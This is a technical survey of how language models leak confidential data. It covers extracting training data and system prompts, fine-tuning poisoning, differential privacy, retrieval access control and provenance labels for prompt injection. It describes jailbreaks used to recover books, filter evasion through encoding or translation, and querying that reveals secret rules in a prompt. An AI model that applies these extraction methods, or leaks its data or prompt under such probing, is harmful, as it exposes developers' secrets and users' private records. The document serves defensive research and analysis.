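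Researchers usually want a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they claim extraction. This threshold suits books, but passwords are too short to meet it. If a model outputs a random 16-digit number from its training data, that is convincing evidence on its own, because the model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. Outputting someone's correct job title is weak evidence at any length unless the tester also prompts the model about people who were absent from the training data.

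### Extraction from production and fine-tuned models

Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from open models in 2023. ChatGPT was harder to attack because its developers had trained it to converse, and it seldom just continued a passage. The researchers found a kind of prompt that disrupted this behaviour and made ChatGPT emit training data at 150 times its normal rate.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt altered to get around the model's training to refuse. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. These are their best results for the first Harry Potter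 book:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Most of the other runs recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. These percentages are a poor guide to what would happen to one private email, because the researchers mainly picked books they knew an open model had memorised, and popular books exist in many copies online. The results still show that refusal training is not a dependable barrier.

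Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it had learned to withhold. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. One experiment used only novels by Haruki Murakami for training. The researchers then gave the models summaries of other authors' books and sampled 100 outputs for each. They report recovering up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book, with unbroken passages of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had produced no matching passage longer than 26 words.

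In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper, who also worked on the study of commercial models, rejects these percentages but accepts the long passages as real extraction. The percentages count any run of five matching words, pooled from about a hundred times as much text as the book contains, and the summaries in the prompts may give away some of the wording. The breakdown by Liu and colleagues supports this objection. In the tests on unfamiliar authors, 76.6 per cent of the words counted as recovered were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent in runs of 50 or more. But GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 per cent of *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more. The summaries alone are unlikely to explain such long passages, because models fine-tuned on synthetic stories produced almost none from the same kind of prompt.

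A company's fine-tuning data can also leak, and an outsider who contributes to it can increase the leakage. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned open models on about 5,000 mathematics and coding exercises, which stood in for records collected from many users. They measured the share of questions an attacker could recover almost word for word from the model's replies alone. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share rose from 2.38 to 8.84 per cent when the attacker had added 50 crafted records to the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 1.90 to 5.85 per cent. The best filter they tried missed most of the crafted records.

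Exercises resemble each other more than private emails do, so the rates may not carry over to emails. The comparison with and without the attacker's records is still informative because it concerns the condition behind robust declassification. Here the attacker increased the release of other people's data before the assistant had answered any questions.

### Why labels do not survive training

Each training step uses a batch of records to update the weights, and the next step starts from the updated weights, so every record can affect every number in the finished model. Combined data takes the strictest confidentiality label of its parts. The weights, and every reply computed from them, therefore need a label at least as strict as every training record's.

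Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, express the requirement as a version of noninterference. Let D be all the company's data, U the people taking part in a conversation, and D_U the part of D that every one of them may read. A system f that answers a query x satisfies noninterference if, for any other dataset D′ and any set S of possible outputs,

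```
D_U = D′_U   implies   Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]
```

If some participant may not read a document, changing that document must not change the probability of any answer. A model fine-tuned on the whole document set D fails this requirement if even one forbidden document changes the probability of one answer. A sound label would restrict the model's replies to people who may read everything in D, and a large company may have no such person.

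This label is far too cautious for most replies, which depend very little on most records. But nobody can safely relax it for individual replies, because an output from such a model can be attributed with certainty only to the entire dataset. Integrity labels have the same problem. If the training set contains even one email from a stranger, every reply must be labeled untrusted as well as secret, and the rules of Cecchetti and colleagues forbid a program to declassify or endorse data that is both.

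Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, accept the strict label and build around it. A user gets access to a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document that went into it. Suppose that Alice and Bob may read the salary sheet, Bob and Chuck may read the project plan, and all three may read the staff handbook. The company then has these options:

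| Training documents | Who may use the model | Documents × users |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook | Alice, Bob, Chuck | 3 |
| Handbook and salary sheet | Alice, Bob | 4 |
| Handbook and project plan | Bob, Chuck | 4 |
| All three | Bob | 3 |

The more documents a model is trained on, the fewer users may have access to it. One way to balance them is to maximise the number of documents times the number of users, as in the last column, but finding the maximum is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Bhatt and colleagues therefore start from each access list that occurs in the company, collect the documents that everyone on it may read, and add anyone else who may read them all. Microsoft offers an initial version of this method in its Copilot Tuning product. Training a separate model for every possible group would be more flexible, but would require more than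 a million models for just 20 employees.

### Leaving data out and removing duplicates

A record left out of training cannot leak from the weights unless another training record repeats its contents. It is hard to find everything that should be excluded. Software can search for telephone and account numbers because they follow a pattern, but a plan to close a factory looks like any other business text. Bhatt and colleagues consider removing such details by software insufficient for company data, and often inapplicable. Excluding whole mailboxes and folders is cruder but more dependable, since it requires only that people store sensitive material in the right place.

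Removing duplicates helps protect confidential data that remains in the training set. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) summarises earlier work which found that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data, and the amount of context in the prompt. Deduplication reduces only the number of occurrences.

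A model can memorise a passage that occurs only once in its training data. Al Sahili and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, on 1,000 such passages. They supplied the first 50 tokens of each, generated 20 candidate endings and picked the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. With their best generation settings, the chosen ending matched the original exactly for 50.7 per cent of the passages. The passages come from a benchmark designed for extraction research, so this figure is not the rate for ordinary text. Elaborate ranking methods did little better than picking the most probable ending, so an attacker needs no special statistical skill.

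Deduplication software also tends to miss a fact that is repeated in different words. If ten colleagues discuss a dismissal in ten separate emails, there may be no duplicate text to remove.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one record without anyone having to decide which records are sensitive. Let M be a randomised training procedure that turns a dataset into weights. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible weights,

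```
Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ
```

The smaller ε and δ are, the less difference the record can make. If both are zero, it makes none.

The usual method is DP-SGD, which modifies ordinary training. At each step, the software computes how each record in the batch would change the weights, then scales down any change above a fixed size. It adds the changes together, adds random noise, and uses the result to update the weights. The scaling limits how much one record can change the weights, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

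The inequality is about the model's weights, but it also covers the model's outputs on every prompt. For any prompt and output, let S be the set of all weights that produce that output from that prompt. The inequality holds for every set of weights, including S. If the model samples its replies at random, the same argument works for each possible result of the random draws, and therefore for their average. The inequality still holds if an attacker inspects the weights before choosing a prompt, because the choice is then just another computation on the weights. Refusal training has no comparable guarantee, because a model's success against a thousand prompts does not show that it will withstand the next one.

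For example, suppose one training record contains a random six-digit door code. A model trained without this record might produce the code by luck, with a probability of one in a million. If ε is 2, then e^ε is about 7.4, so a model trained with the record produces the code with a probability of at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. The bound also applies to a series of questions. If the series would produce the code by luck with a probability of one in 1,000, training on the record can raise this to at most 7.4 in 1,000, plus δ.

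Now suppose that k records contain the code. One can add them to the dataset one at a time and apply the inequality at each step. If p₀ is the probability without any of them and p_k the probability with all of them, then

```
p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))
```

With ε = 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion, the second term is negligible here, and the limits are as follows:

| Records containing the code | Factor e^(2k) | Highest possible chance of the code |
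|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 54.6 | 55 in a million |
| 3 | 403 | 403 in a million |
| 5 | 22,026 | 2.2 per cent |
| 7 | 1,202,604 | No limit |

If seven records contain the code, the formula's upper limit on the probability of disclosure is above 1, so it no longer rules anything out. The model may still not reveal the code, because the formula gives a limit and not a prediction. An email thread soon produces seven such records if each reply quotes the ones before it. The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who plants records. Differential privacy strictly limits the influence of one planted record, but with 50 of them the limit rises to a factor of e¹⁰⁰.

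A company can protect a larger unit than a record, such as everything that one employee has written, but this requires more noise. It protects information that one employee repeats across many records, but not a plan that twenty people discussed. Bhatt and colleagues argue that protecting such large groups of related records would make a model perform too poorly to be useful.

Wutschitz and colleagues treat differentially private training as a form of declassification. The training data is secret, but the company may give the weights a more permissive label once it judges that ε and δ are small enough. The researchers note that in theory only values of ε up to 1 offer meaningful protection, while in practice values up to 10 have stopped particular attacks.

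### What private training costs

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. The guarantee (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units, so the last row of the table above may apply to a secret in a repeated document.

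Google also tested VaultGemma directly by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it produced the next 50, allowing for small differences. The test detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some. This is reassuring about the repeated documents, but the test used only one kind of prompt and does not extend the guarantee.

The cost in ability was considerable. These scores compare VaultGemma with a model of similar size trained without differential privacy and with the much older GPT-2:

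| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues put the gap at roughly five years of progress. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when the models wrote about given topics. VaultGemma's factual accuracy score averaged 43.2 per cent on artificial intelligence, compared with 51.9 for Gemma 3 and 27.7 for GPT-2. On science it averaged 39.5 per cent, hardly more than GPT-2's 39.1. Not all of the difference from Gemma 3 is due to privacy, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe.

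Applying differential privacy only while fine-tuning an ordinary public model on company data takes less compute than applying it throughout training. This protects the company's records to the extent that they are independent of each other, but it does not protect personal data that the model had already memorised from the web.

### Unlearning and output filters

A company may discover a secret in a model it has already trained. Retraining the model without the affected records removes their influence but takes a lot of compute. Unlearning methods use less compute, adjusting the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen those records. A developer can check that the model no longer produces the secret for the prompts they try, but this does not show that the weights no longer encode it. Cooper and colleagues make the general point that failing to extract a passage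 is no evidence that the model did not train on it.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a reason for caution about unlearning, although it tested ordinary alignment training. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced large parts of their test books. The version Meta trained to follow instructions reproduced almost none, but after fine-tuning on Murakami's novels it produced most of the text again. An unlearning method that only makes a secret harder to elicit may fail in the same way, especially if the attacker can fine-tune the model. Unlearning would deserve more trust if it came with a proof that the new weights are distributed almost as they would be after retraining without the secret.

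Output filters inspect each reply and leave the weights unchanged. A filter with a list of secrets can reliably block exact copies of them, which is useful for passwords. It is less reliable when the text is split up or altered. Ahmed and colleagues found that asking for shorter replies helped them get past commercial systems' filters. A filter also cannot determine whether a sentence about pay came from the public handbook or from a salary sheet that this user may not read, because the text carries no record of its origin. Classifiers that judge replies more generally, and attackers who adapt to them, create further measurement problems.

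### Keeping the data in a store

The remaining option is to train the model on public data only and let it look up confidential documents when it needs them. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a document store for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's context. If the search covers only documents that the user may read, Wutschitz and colleagues write the system as

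```
f(x, D, U) = g(x, D_U)
```

where g is the public model. The documents outside D_U do not appear on the right-hand side, so they cannot affect the answer, and the system satisfies noninterference for them. This holds whatever the user types, because no prompt can make a model repeat a document that it has never received.

Revoking access is also simple. If Chuck leaves the project, the company removes him from the plan's access list, and the system no longer retrieves the plan when he asks a question. If the company had fine-tuned the model on the plan, it would have to retrain the model or stop Chuck from using it at all.

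Wutschitz and colleagues compared the two approaches on scientific articles from the publisher Elsevier, treating each article's authors as the people allowed to read it. They measured how well GPT-3 predicted the rest of an abstract from its first tenth, using perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3 alone scored 10.9, and fine-tuning it on all the articles improved this only to 10.6. Retrieving from the same authors' other articles gave 9.71, but retrieving from a random author's articles gave 11.2, which was worse than no retrieval.

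GPT-3 is an old model, and predicting abstracts is a narrow task. Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning embeds a company's specialist knowledge more effectively, and they would use retrieval alongside it. It would be reasonable to fine-tune on templates and terminology that all staff may read, and to keep salaries and contracts in the retrieval store.

The guarantee depends on the access lists. If someone has shared the salary sheet with the whole company by mistake, the assistant will find it for anyone who asks. The guarantee also doesn't protect users from attacks that rely only on data they are entitled to read. In the calendar-invitation attack, Gemini needed access only to the victim's own calendar, which also contained the attacker's text.

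Checking only the user's rights is also insufficient when someone else will receive the answer. If Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply to Bob, Bhatt and colleagues would let it retrieve only documents that both of them may read. Otherwise, Bob could put instructions in his email that make the assistant hide Alice's data in the draft, possibly in a form she would miss when checking it. Applied strictly, this rule keeps Alice's calendar out of any reply to a client, so telling the client whether she is free on Thursday still requires declassifying that information.

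## Protecting system prompts

The system prompt has to be in the model's context in every conversation, including conversations with people who want to copy it. A developer therefore can't keep it in a document store with access lists, as a company can with its salary sheet.

### What a leaked prompt gives away

A system prompt usually specifies the model's role, the steps it should follow, the tools it may call, the format of its replies and what it should refuse. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the prompts of 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms. They sent every attack query ten times and counted a leak if the developer confirmed it, or if at least seven of the ten replies agreed and two researchers independently judged the text to be the prompt.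 Between 81 and 93.5 per cent of the applications leaked their prompts, depending on the platform.

The leaked prompts contained the following:

| Content | Share of leaking applications | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions and operating rules | 100% | Enough to copy the application |
| Workflow details, such as tool names and parameters | 5.1% | Knowledge of which tools to try to misuse |
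| Material from the knowledge base | 4.7% | Private documents, which may include customer data |
| The developer's personal details | 2.9% | Names, telephone numbers and home addresses |
| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% | Use of another service at the developer's expense |
| Rules against jailbreaks and injections | 0.8% | A description of the defences to get around |

The 1.6 per cent amounts to about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the developer's key to a mapping service, and anyone who extracted the prompt could have used that key.

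A leaked business rule is less serious if something other than the model enforces it. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, by the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. It warns that attackers who learn the limit might get around it. But if the payment system checks every transfer, a customer who knows the limit still can't exceed it. OWASP therefore considers the fundamental fault to be leaving authorisation to the model.

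### Measuring extraction

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, defined two tests for a guess g at a prompt p. An exact match requires every sentence of p to appear in g. An approximate match uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps:

```
|LCS(p, g)| / |p| ≥ 0.9
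```

One study tested simple attack queries on 11 models of the time, with no defences in place. On average, the attacks recovered approximate versions of between 67.9 and 95.2 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model, and 86 per cent for GPT-4. Extracting one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

The word overlap between an attacker's guess and the real system prompt can be a poor guide to what the attacker has learned. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells an agent to read the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. A guess that the agent must refuse to do these things scored 84 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap, while a guess that described the task correctly but with different wording and formatting scored 27.

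Li and colleagues therefore measure three things. Fidelity is how closely the guess resembles the original prompt in wording, meaning and key terms. Functionality is how closely a model running on the guess behaves like the original. Adversarial utility is how much the guess raises the success rate of another attack, such as a prompt injection. These measures also have gaps. The key-term score counts only how many of the original's terms appear in the guess, so one guess in their examples scored 100 despite adding duties, such as considering supplier reliability, that were not in the original.

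An attacker cannot compare an extracted system prompt with the original, but can check whether several extractions agree, since fabricated prompts often differ between attempts. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether each extraction was correct by comparing it with the others. For the models they report in detail, its confident guesses were right more than 90 per cent of the time, except on the small model Alpaca-7B, where the figure was 80 per cent.

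*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses among 28 extraction strategies and judges which ones work by whether their results agree. In tests with known prompts, agreement correlated strongly with similarity to the real prompt (r = 0.94). The paper reports successful extraction from all 41 commercial models tested, but this result relies on agreement alone and is much weaker than it sounds. Only one model, Grok, gave its prompt word for word, and 68 per cent of the extractions contained little beyond a basic identity and generic principles. Eleven models named the wrong developer, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to training on other companies' model outputs. A model can consistently repeat an identity or generic principles without having read them in a system prompt, so agreement is more convincing when the extractions share something specific, such as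 an unusual function name.

### Results on recent models

Zheng and colleagues also put known prompts into four of the leading models of January 2026. They scored the extractions by semantic similarity, converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Without any defence, the scores ranged from 0.600 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.790 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Prompts for different assistants already have a good deal in common, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that 60 per cent of the prompt leaked.

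Finished products also leaked their system prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, disclosed a 6,973-token prompt when asked directly. Its subagents, which handle parts of a task, refused at first but disclosed theirs when the main agent used extraction strategies on them. The researchers could compare the prompt extracted from Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, with the published source code, and the extraction scored 0.872.

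System prompts are harder to extract when they are longer and more structured, and when the attacker sees only the final answer and not the intermediate output. Li and colleagues found this by testing attacks on 150 prompts, from about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens long, on the older model GPT-4o. Their attack recovered 30.9 per cent of the key terms on average. Three earlier methods, which reconstruct the prompt from an assistant's answers to innocuous questions, such as what it does, recovered between 0.3 and 10.4 per cent. These methods often captured the application's general purpose but few of its details.

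### Why behaviour reveals part of the prompt

Suppose only the developer may read the system prompt, s, and only the user may read the user's message, x. The model computes its reply, M(s, x), from both. Nobody may read both inputs, so under the rule for combining reader sets, nobody may read the reply. If the developer may also read users' messages, the developer may read the reply, but the user still may not. The developer must therefore declassify the prompt's influence on the model's behaviour before the application can answer users, even if the reply never quotes the prompt.

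How much this reveals depends on the questions. After a user has sent messages x₁ to xₙ and received replies y₁ to yₙ, the prompts that remain possible are

```
K = { s : M(s, xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n }
```

(This assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same input. If it samples its replies at random, the user has to repeat questions and gets probabilities.)

For example, suppose a shop's assistant has a secret instruction to approve refunds up to a limit, which is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100. A customer asks whether a refund of $51 is possible. Either answer leaves 50 possible limits, and the customer can choose each further amount to rule out about half of the rest, leaving at most 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and then 1. After seven ordinary answers, the customer knows the exact limit. The assistant could avoid this only by answering inconsistently or not answering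 questions about refunds.

The customer also chooses what the assistant reveals, so the release isn't robust. In Battleship, endorsing the other player's messages solves this problem because trusted code limits what each answer reveals. The assistant has no such code, and a different message might make the model recite its whole prompt. Under qualified robustness, a developer who endorses arbitrary messages must therefore count the entire prompt as potentially released.

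This suggests asking, for each item in a prompt, whether changing it should change what users see. If so, as with the refund limit, users can learn at least part of the item by using the application. If not, as with an API key, the model doesn't need it. Drawing on practice, OWASP similarly notes that attackers can work out many of a prompt's guardrails from the application's responses, without seeing the wording.

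### Telling the model to keep the prompt secret

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids the model to disclose the prompt. About 52 per cent of the leaking applications in the study by Yang and colleagues had such an instruction. These instructions therefore often fail, but their failure rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the applications that did not leak also had them.

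Zheng and colleagues provide a better comparison. They tested each of the four models with no defence, with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, and with a long instruction that described known attacks and how to respond to them. These are the similarity scores, where lower means better protection:

| Model | No defence | Simple instruction | Instruction describing attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
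| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |

The simple instruction reduced similarity by 6 per cent on average and the long one by 18.4 per cent. The long instruction listed the researchers' own catalogue of attacks, an advantage it would not have in practice. Other additions to a prompt can increase leakage. *PSM* (2025), a paper on rewriting prompts to leak less, cites earlier work in which marking off the instructions with XML tags had this effect.

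To investigate why attacks succeed, Yang and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one, in three small open models. In successful attacks, the models gave the attacker's query much more weight than the defensive instruction, starting with the first word of the reply. The difference was small in the early stages of the calculation, but the step that converts raw scores into weights amplified it.

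Developers also depend on how the model's maker trained it to rank instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of whether a malicious user can extract a secret from the system prompt. It reports that gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, had become worse on tests of how it ranks instructions. An application can therefore lose some protection when its model is upgraded, even if the developer doesn't change the prompt.

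### Filtering replies and substituting the prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested an output filter that blocked any reply containing five consecutive words from the prompt. It completely stopped their original attack on three models, including GPT-4. The researchers then asked models to disguise the output reversibly, such as by putting a symbol between the words. The altered attack almost never worked on Alpaca-7B, which was bad at following such instructions, but recovered 68 to 80 per cent of the prompts from the more capable Llama-2-chat-70B.

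Translation can also get a system prompt past a filter. Microsoft's Bing Chat would not disclose its prompt in English, probably because of a filter, but did so in Japanese. A filter could check translations, but it would have to cover every language and encoding the model can produce.

PromptKeeper, a more elaborate filter, uses statistics of a reply to test whether it leaks the prompt. If the test indicates a leak, PromptKeeper generates another reply with a dummy prompt in place of the real one, so the replacement can't reveal the real prompt's contents. Yang and colleagues found that PromptKeeper replaces many harmless replies, because ordinary replies vary more than its design allows for.

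Other defences substitute something else for the prompt from the start. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the readable prompt with numbers trained to produce similar behaviour, so that there is no text for the model to repeat. *PSM* describes a third method, ProxyPrompt, whose substitute is meant to be useless to anyone who extracts it. Yang and colleagues compared several defences on 50 prompts of the kind that real applications use. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and these are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

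| Defence | Amount of the prompt revealed | Quality of ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt (four versions) | 5.63 to 7.09 | 7.13 to 7.59 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 |

PromptKeeper protected the other two models better, with disclosure scores of about 2.5, but the quality of ordinary replies fell to 3.99 and 4.45. The substitutes prevented most disclosure with a similar loss of quality. They are trained on only a limited set of example questions, so they reproduce the prompt's effect less well on other questions.

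Yang and colleagues propose keeping the prompt and adding trained numbers after the defensive instruction, to make the model give that instruction more weight. They report that this protects about as well as the substitutes, with usability more than 33 per cent higher. All three models in these tests have seven or eight billion parameters. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a commercial model usually lack.

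Even a substitute that reproduced the original prompt's behaviour exactly would hide only its wording. The shop's assistant would approve the same refunds, so a customer could still find the limit in seven questions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) points out that most defences examine individual messages, replies or prompts. These defences would not detect the customer's probing, because none of the seven questions looks like an attack.

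### Moving secrets and rules into code

OWASP mainly advises keeping sensitive data out of the prompt and enforcing important rules outside the model. In the travel planner, the model could produce a tool call containing only the start and destination, and the surrounding program would add the mapping key and send the request. A user who extracted the whole prompt still wouldn't get the key. They could still use the planner, so the program should limit how many routes each user can request.

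Customer data can go into a store with access lists, as company documents can, so that the model receives only the current customer's record.

A program can enforce a business rule, such as the shop's refund limit, by checking each refund, so that no message can make the model pay out more. But customers can still work out the limit from the program's decisions, as they could from the model's. If the shop wants to hide the limit, the program must also restrict how many amounts a customer can try, much as the email assistant's policy limited how many days a contact could ask about.

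When tasks require different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the privileges its task requires. This also limits the damage if a system prompt that describes the tools leaks, because knowing a tool's name does not give an attacker permission to use it.

The instructions that shape the model's language have to stay in the prompt because no program can apply them for the model. They include guidance on tone, worked examples and explanations of how to handle unusual requests, and they may have taken months to develop.

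### Publishing prompts or treating them as trade secrets

Some companies make their system prompts public. Zheng and colleagues note that xAI published Grok's system prompt on GitHub, and that the prompts of Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI are in open-source code. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues checked an extraction against a version of Claude 3's prompt that was already public. OWASP advises developers not to consider a system prompt a secret or use it as a security control.

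Publishing a system prompt lets users see what the developer told the assistant to do, but it also helps competitors and possibly attackers. Li and colleagues found that adding an extracted prompt to an injection raised the injection's success rate on chatbots, even with the least effective extraction method. They also changed the injection's wording, which may explain part of the gain. The risk still gives developers a reason to test their safeguards against people who have read the prompt, even if it is unpublished, because prompts often leak.

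Platforms disagree about how serious a leak is. When Yang and colleagues reported their findings, Alibaba and Baidu classified them as medium-severity vulnerabilities. Yang and colleagues also quote OpenAI's policy that model safety issues fit poorly into a bug bounty programme because they are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly.

Unlike the companies that publish their system prompts, OpenEvidence, which runs a medical search assistant, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in February 2025 for trying to extract its prompt. The complaint, quoted by JD Supra, called such a prompt "a proprietary and extremely valuable asset for any AI company". OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway's co-founder had sent its assistant numerous requests designed to get around its safeguards, some attached to medical questions. Pathway replied that prompting a public interface is lawful reverse engineering,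 which can be a strong defence to a trade-secret claim. However, OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to gain access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), so the interface may not have been open to everyone.

The case ended without a ruling on whether an extractable prompt can be a trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the suit after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway. In the Doximity case, a federal judge allowed claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment to proceed, but Bloomberg Law notes that OpenEvidence had already dropped its trade-secret claims. Such claims may deter an identifiable competitor but offer little protection against an anonymous user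 who extracts a prompt and posts it online.

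## Labelling natural-language inputs by their source

A program can protect an API key because its developer has marked which value is the key. Robust declassification also requires a record of which inputs an attacker could have influenced. In an ordinary program, the variables' declared labels provide this record, but an email arrives without labels. The sentence "Please send the forecast to the client as well" could have been typed by the employee, written by a colleague in a shared file or sent by the client in a message, and its wording alone doesn't show whether the author was instructing the assistant.

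### Provenance and content

A label can be based on either the text's provenance, meaning the tool, account or file it came from, or its content, which a classifier or language model evaluates.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels data by its source, marking search results from a company database as secret and trusted, and those from the public web as public and untrusted. Companies already have some of this information. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) point out that corporate mail servers mark messages from outside as external and that office software lets staff attach sensitivity labels to files. Text without a label can get the most restrictive one.

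A label based on an input's content depends on its wording, which often doesn't show whether the input is an attack. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads "Verify system integrity by locating authentication credentials" while analysing documents. This could be a step in a legitimate workflow or an attacker's command. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) adds that every new detector invites a new evasion, so inspecting content "guarantees nothing".

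Information-flow theory gives a more basic reason. A classifier computes its verdict from the attacker's text, so the verdict is untrusted data too. If a system releases a file because the classifier found an email harmless, the email's author has influenced the decision to release it. Checking that a requested time is in the past also uses untrusted input, but unlike "does not look like an attack", that check has an exact meaning that no input can change.

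An attacker can't change a provenance label by rephrasing their text. They would have to take over a trusted account or get the text into a trusted file. But the label can be wrong or too coarse. It records who could write the text, not whether they were honest, so a client's harmless question is labelled untrusted and a message from a colleague's stolen account is labelled trusted. Any guarantee therefore holds only if the labels are correct, which Siddiqui and colleagues state as an assumption.

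Content labels are still useful for making a provenance label stricter, but letting a classifier remove restrictions is risky. To tighten a label, the system can treat a file marked public as secret if a classifier finds a card number in it, or treat a trusted colleague's message as untrusted if the classifier flags it as odd. If the classifier can only add restrictions, a false alarm delays legitimate work, but a missed attack leaves the system no worse off than it would be with provenance labels alone.

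### Where labels get lost

Provenance labels usually apply to a container, such as a message or a file. People and programs constantly move text between containers, often without the label.

| Where the text turns up | Writer that the system usually records | Label it should get | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted email thread | The last sender | Untrusted if any sender in the thread is an outsider | A colleague's own additions also become untrusted |
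| Shared document | The owner or the last editor | Untrusted if any outsider has been able to edit it | One outside collaborator taints the whole file |
| Text that the user pastes | The user | Untrusted, for the pasted part | The user has to confirm actions based on their own notes |
| Prompt carried in a link | The user | Untrusted until the user has read and approved it | A link can no longer start a task with one click |
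| Stored memory | The assistant | The combined label of everything the assistant derived it from | An old untrusted fact keeps blocking new tasks |
| Another agent's output | The other agent | The combined label of everything that agent read | The taint spreads to every agent further along |

Labelling each part of an email thread or document separately reduces some of the problems of labelling it as a whole. A mail program could compare quoted text in a thread with the original messages, so that only altered quotations get the strictest label. A text editor with a full version history could do the same for paragraphs.

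Siddiqui and colleagues instead conclude that a trusted source can endorse information by quoting or repeating it. In their example, an untrusted web page suggests a command, and a university's IT administrator then confirms it. Their system labels the answer trusted because a trusted source has now given the same information. This is reasonable when the administrator has checked the command, but mail programs quote automatically. An employee who forwards a client's message with the words "see below" has not endorsed it, and a system that treats the quotation as an endorsement would trust the client's text as if the employee had written it.

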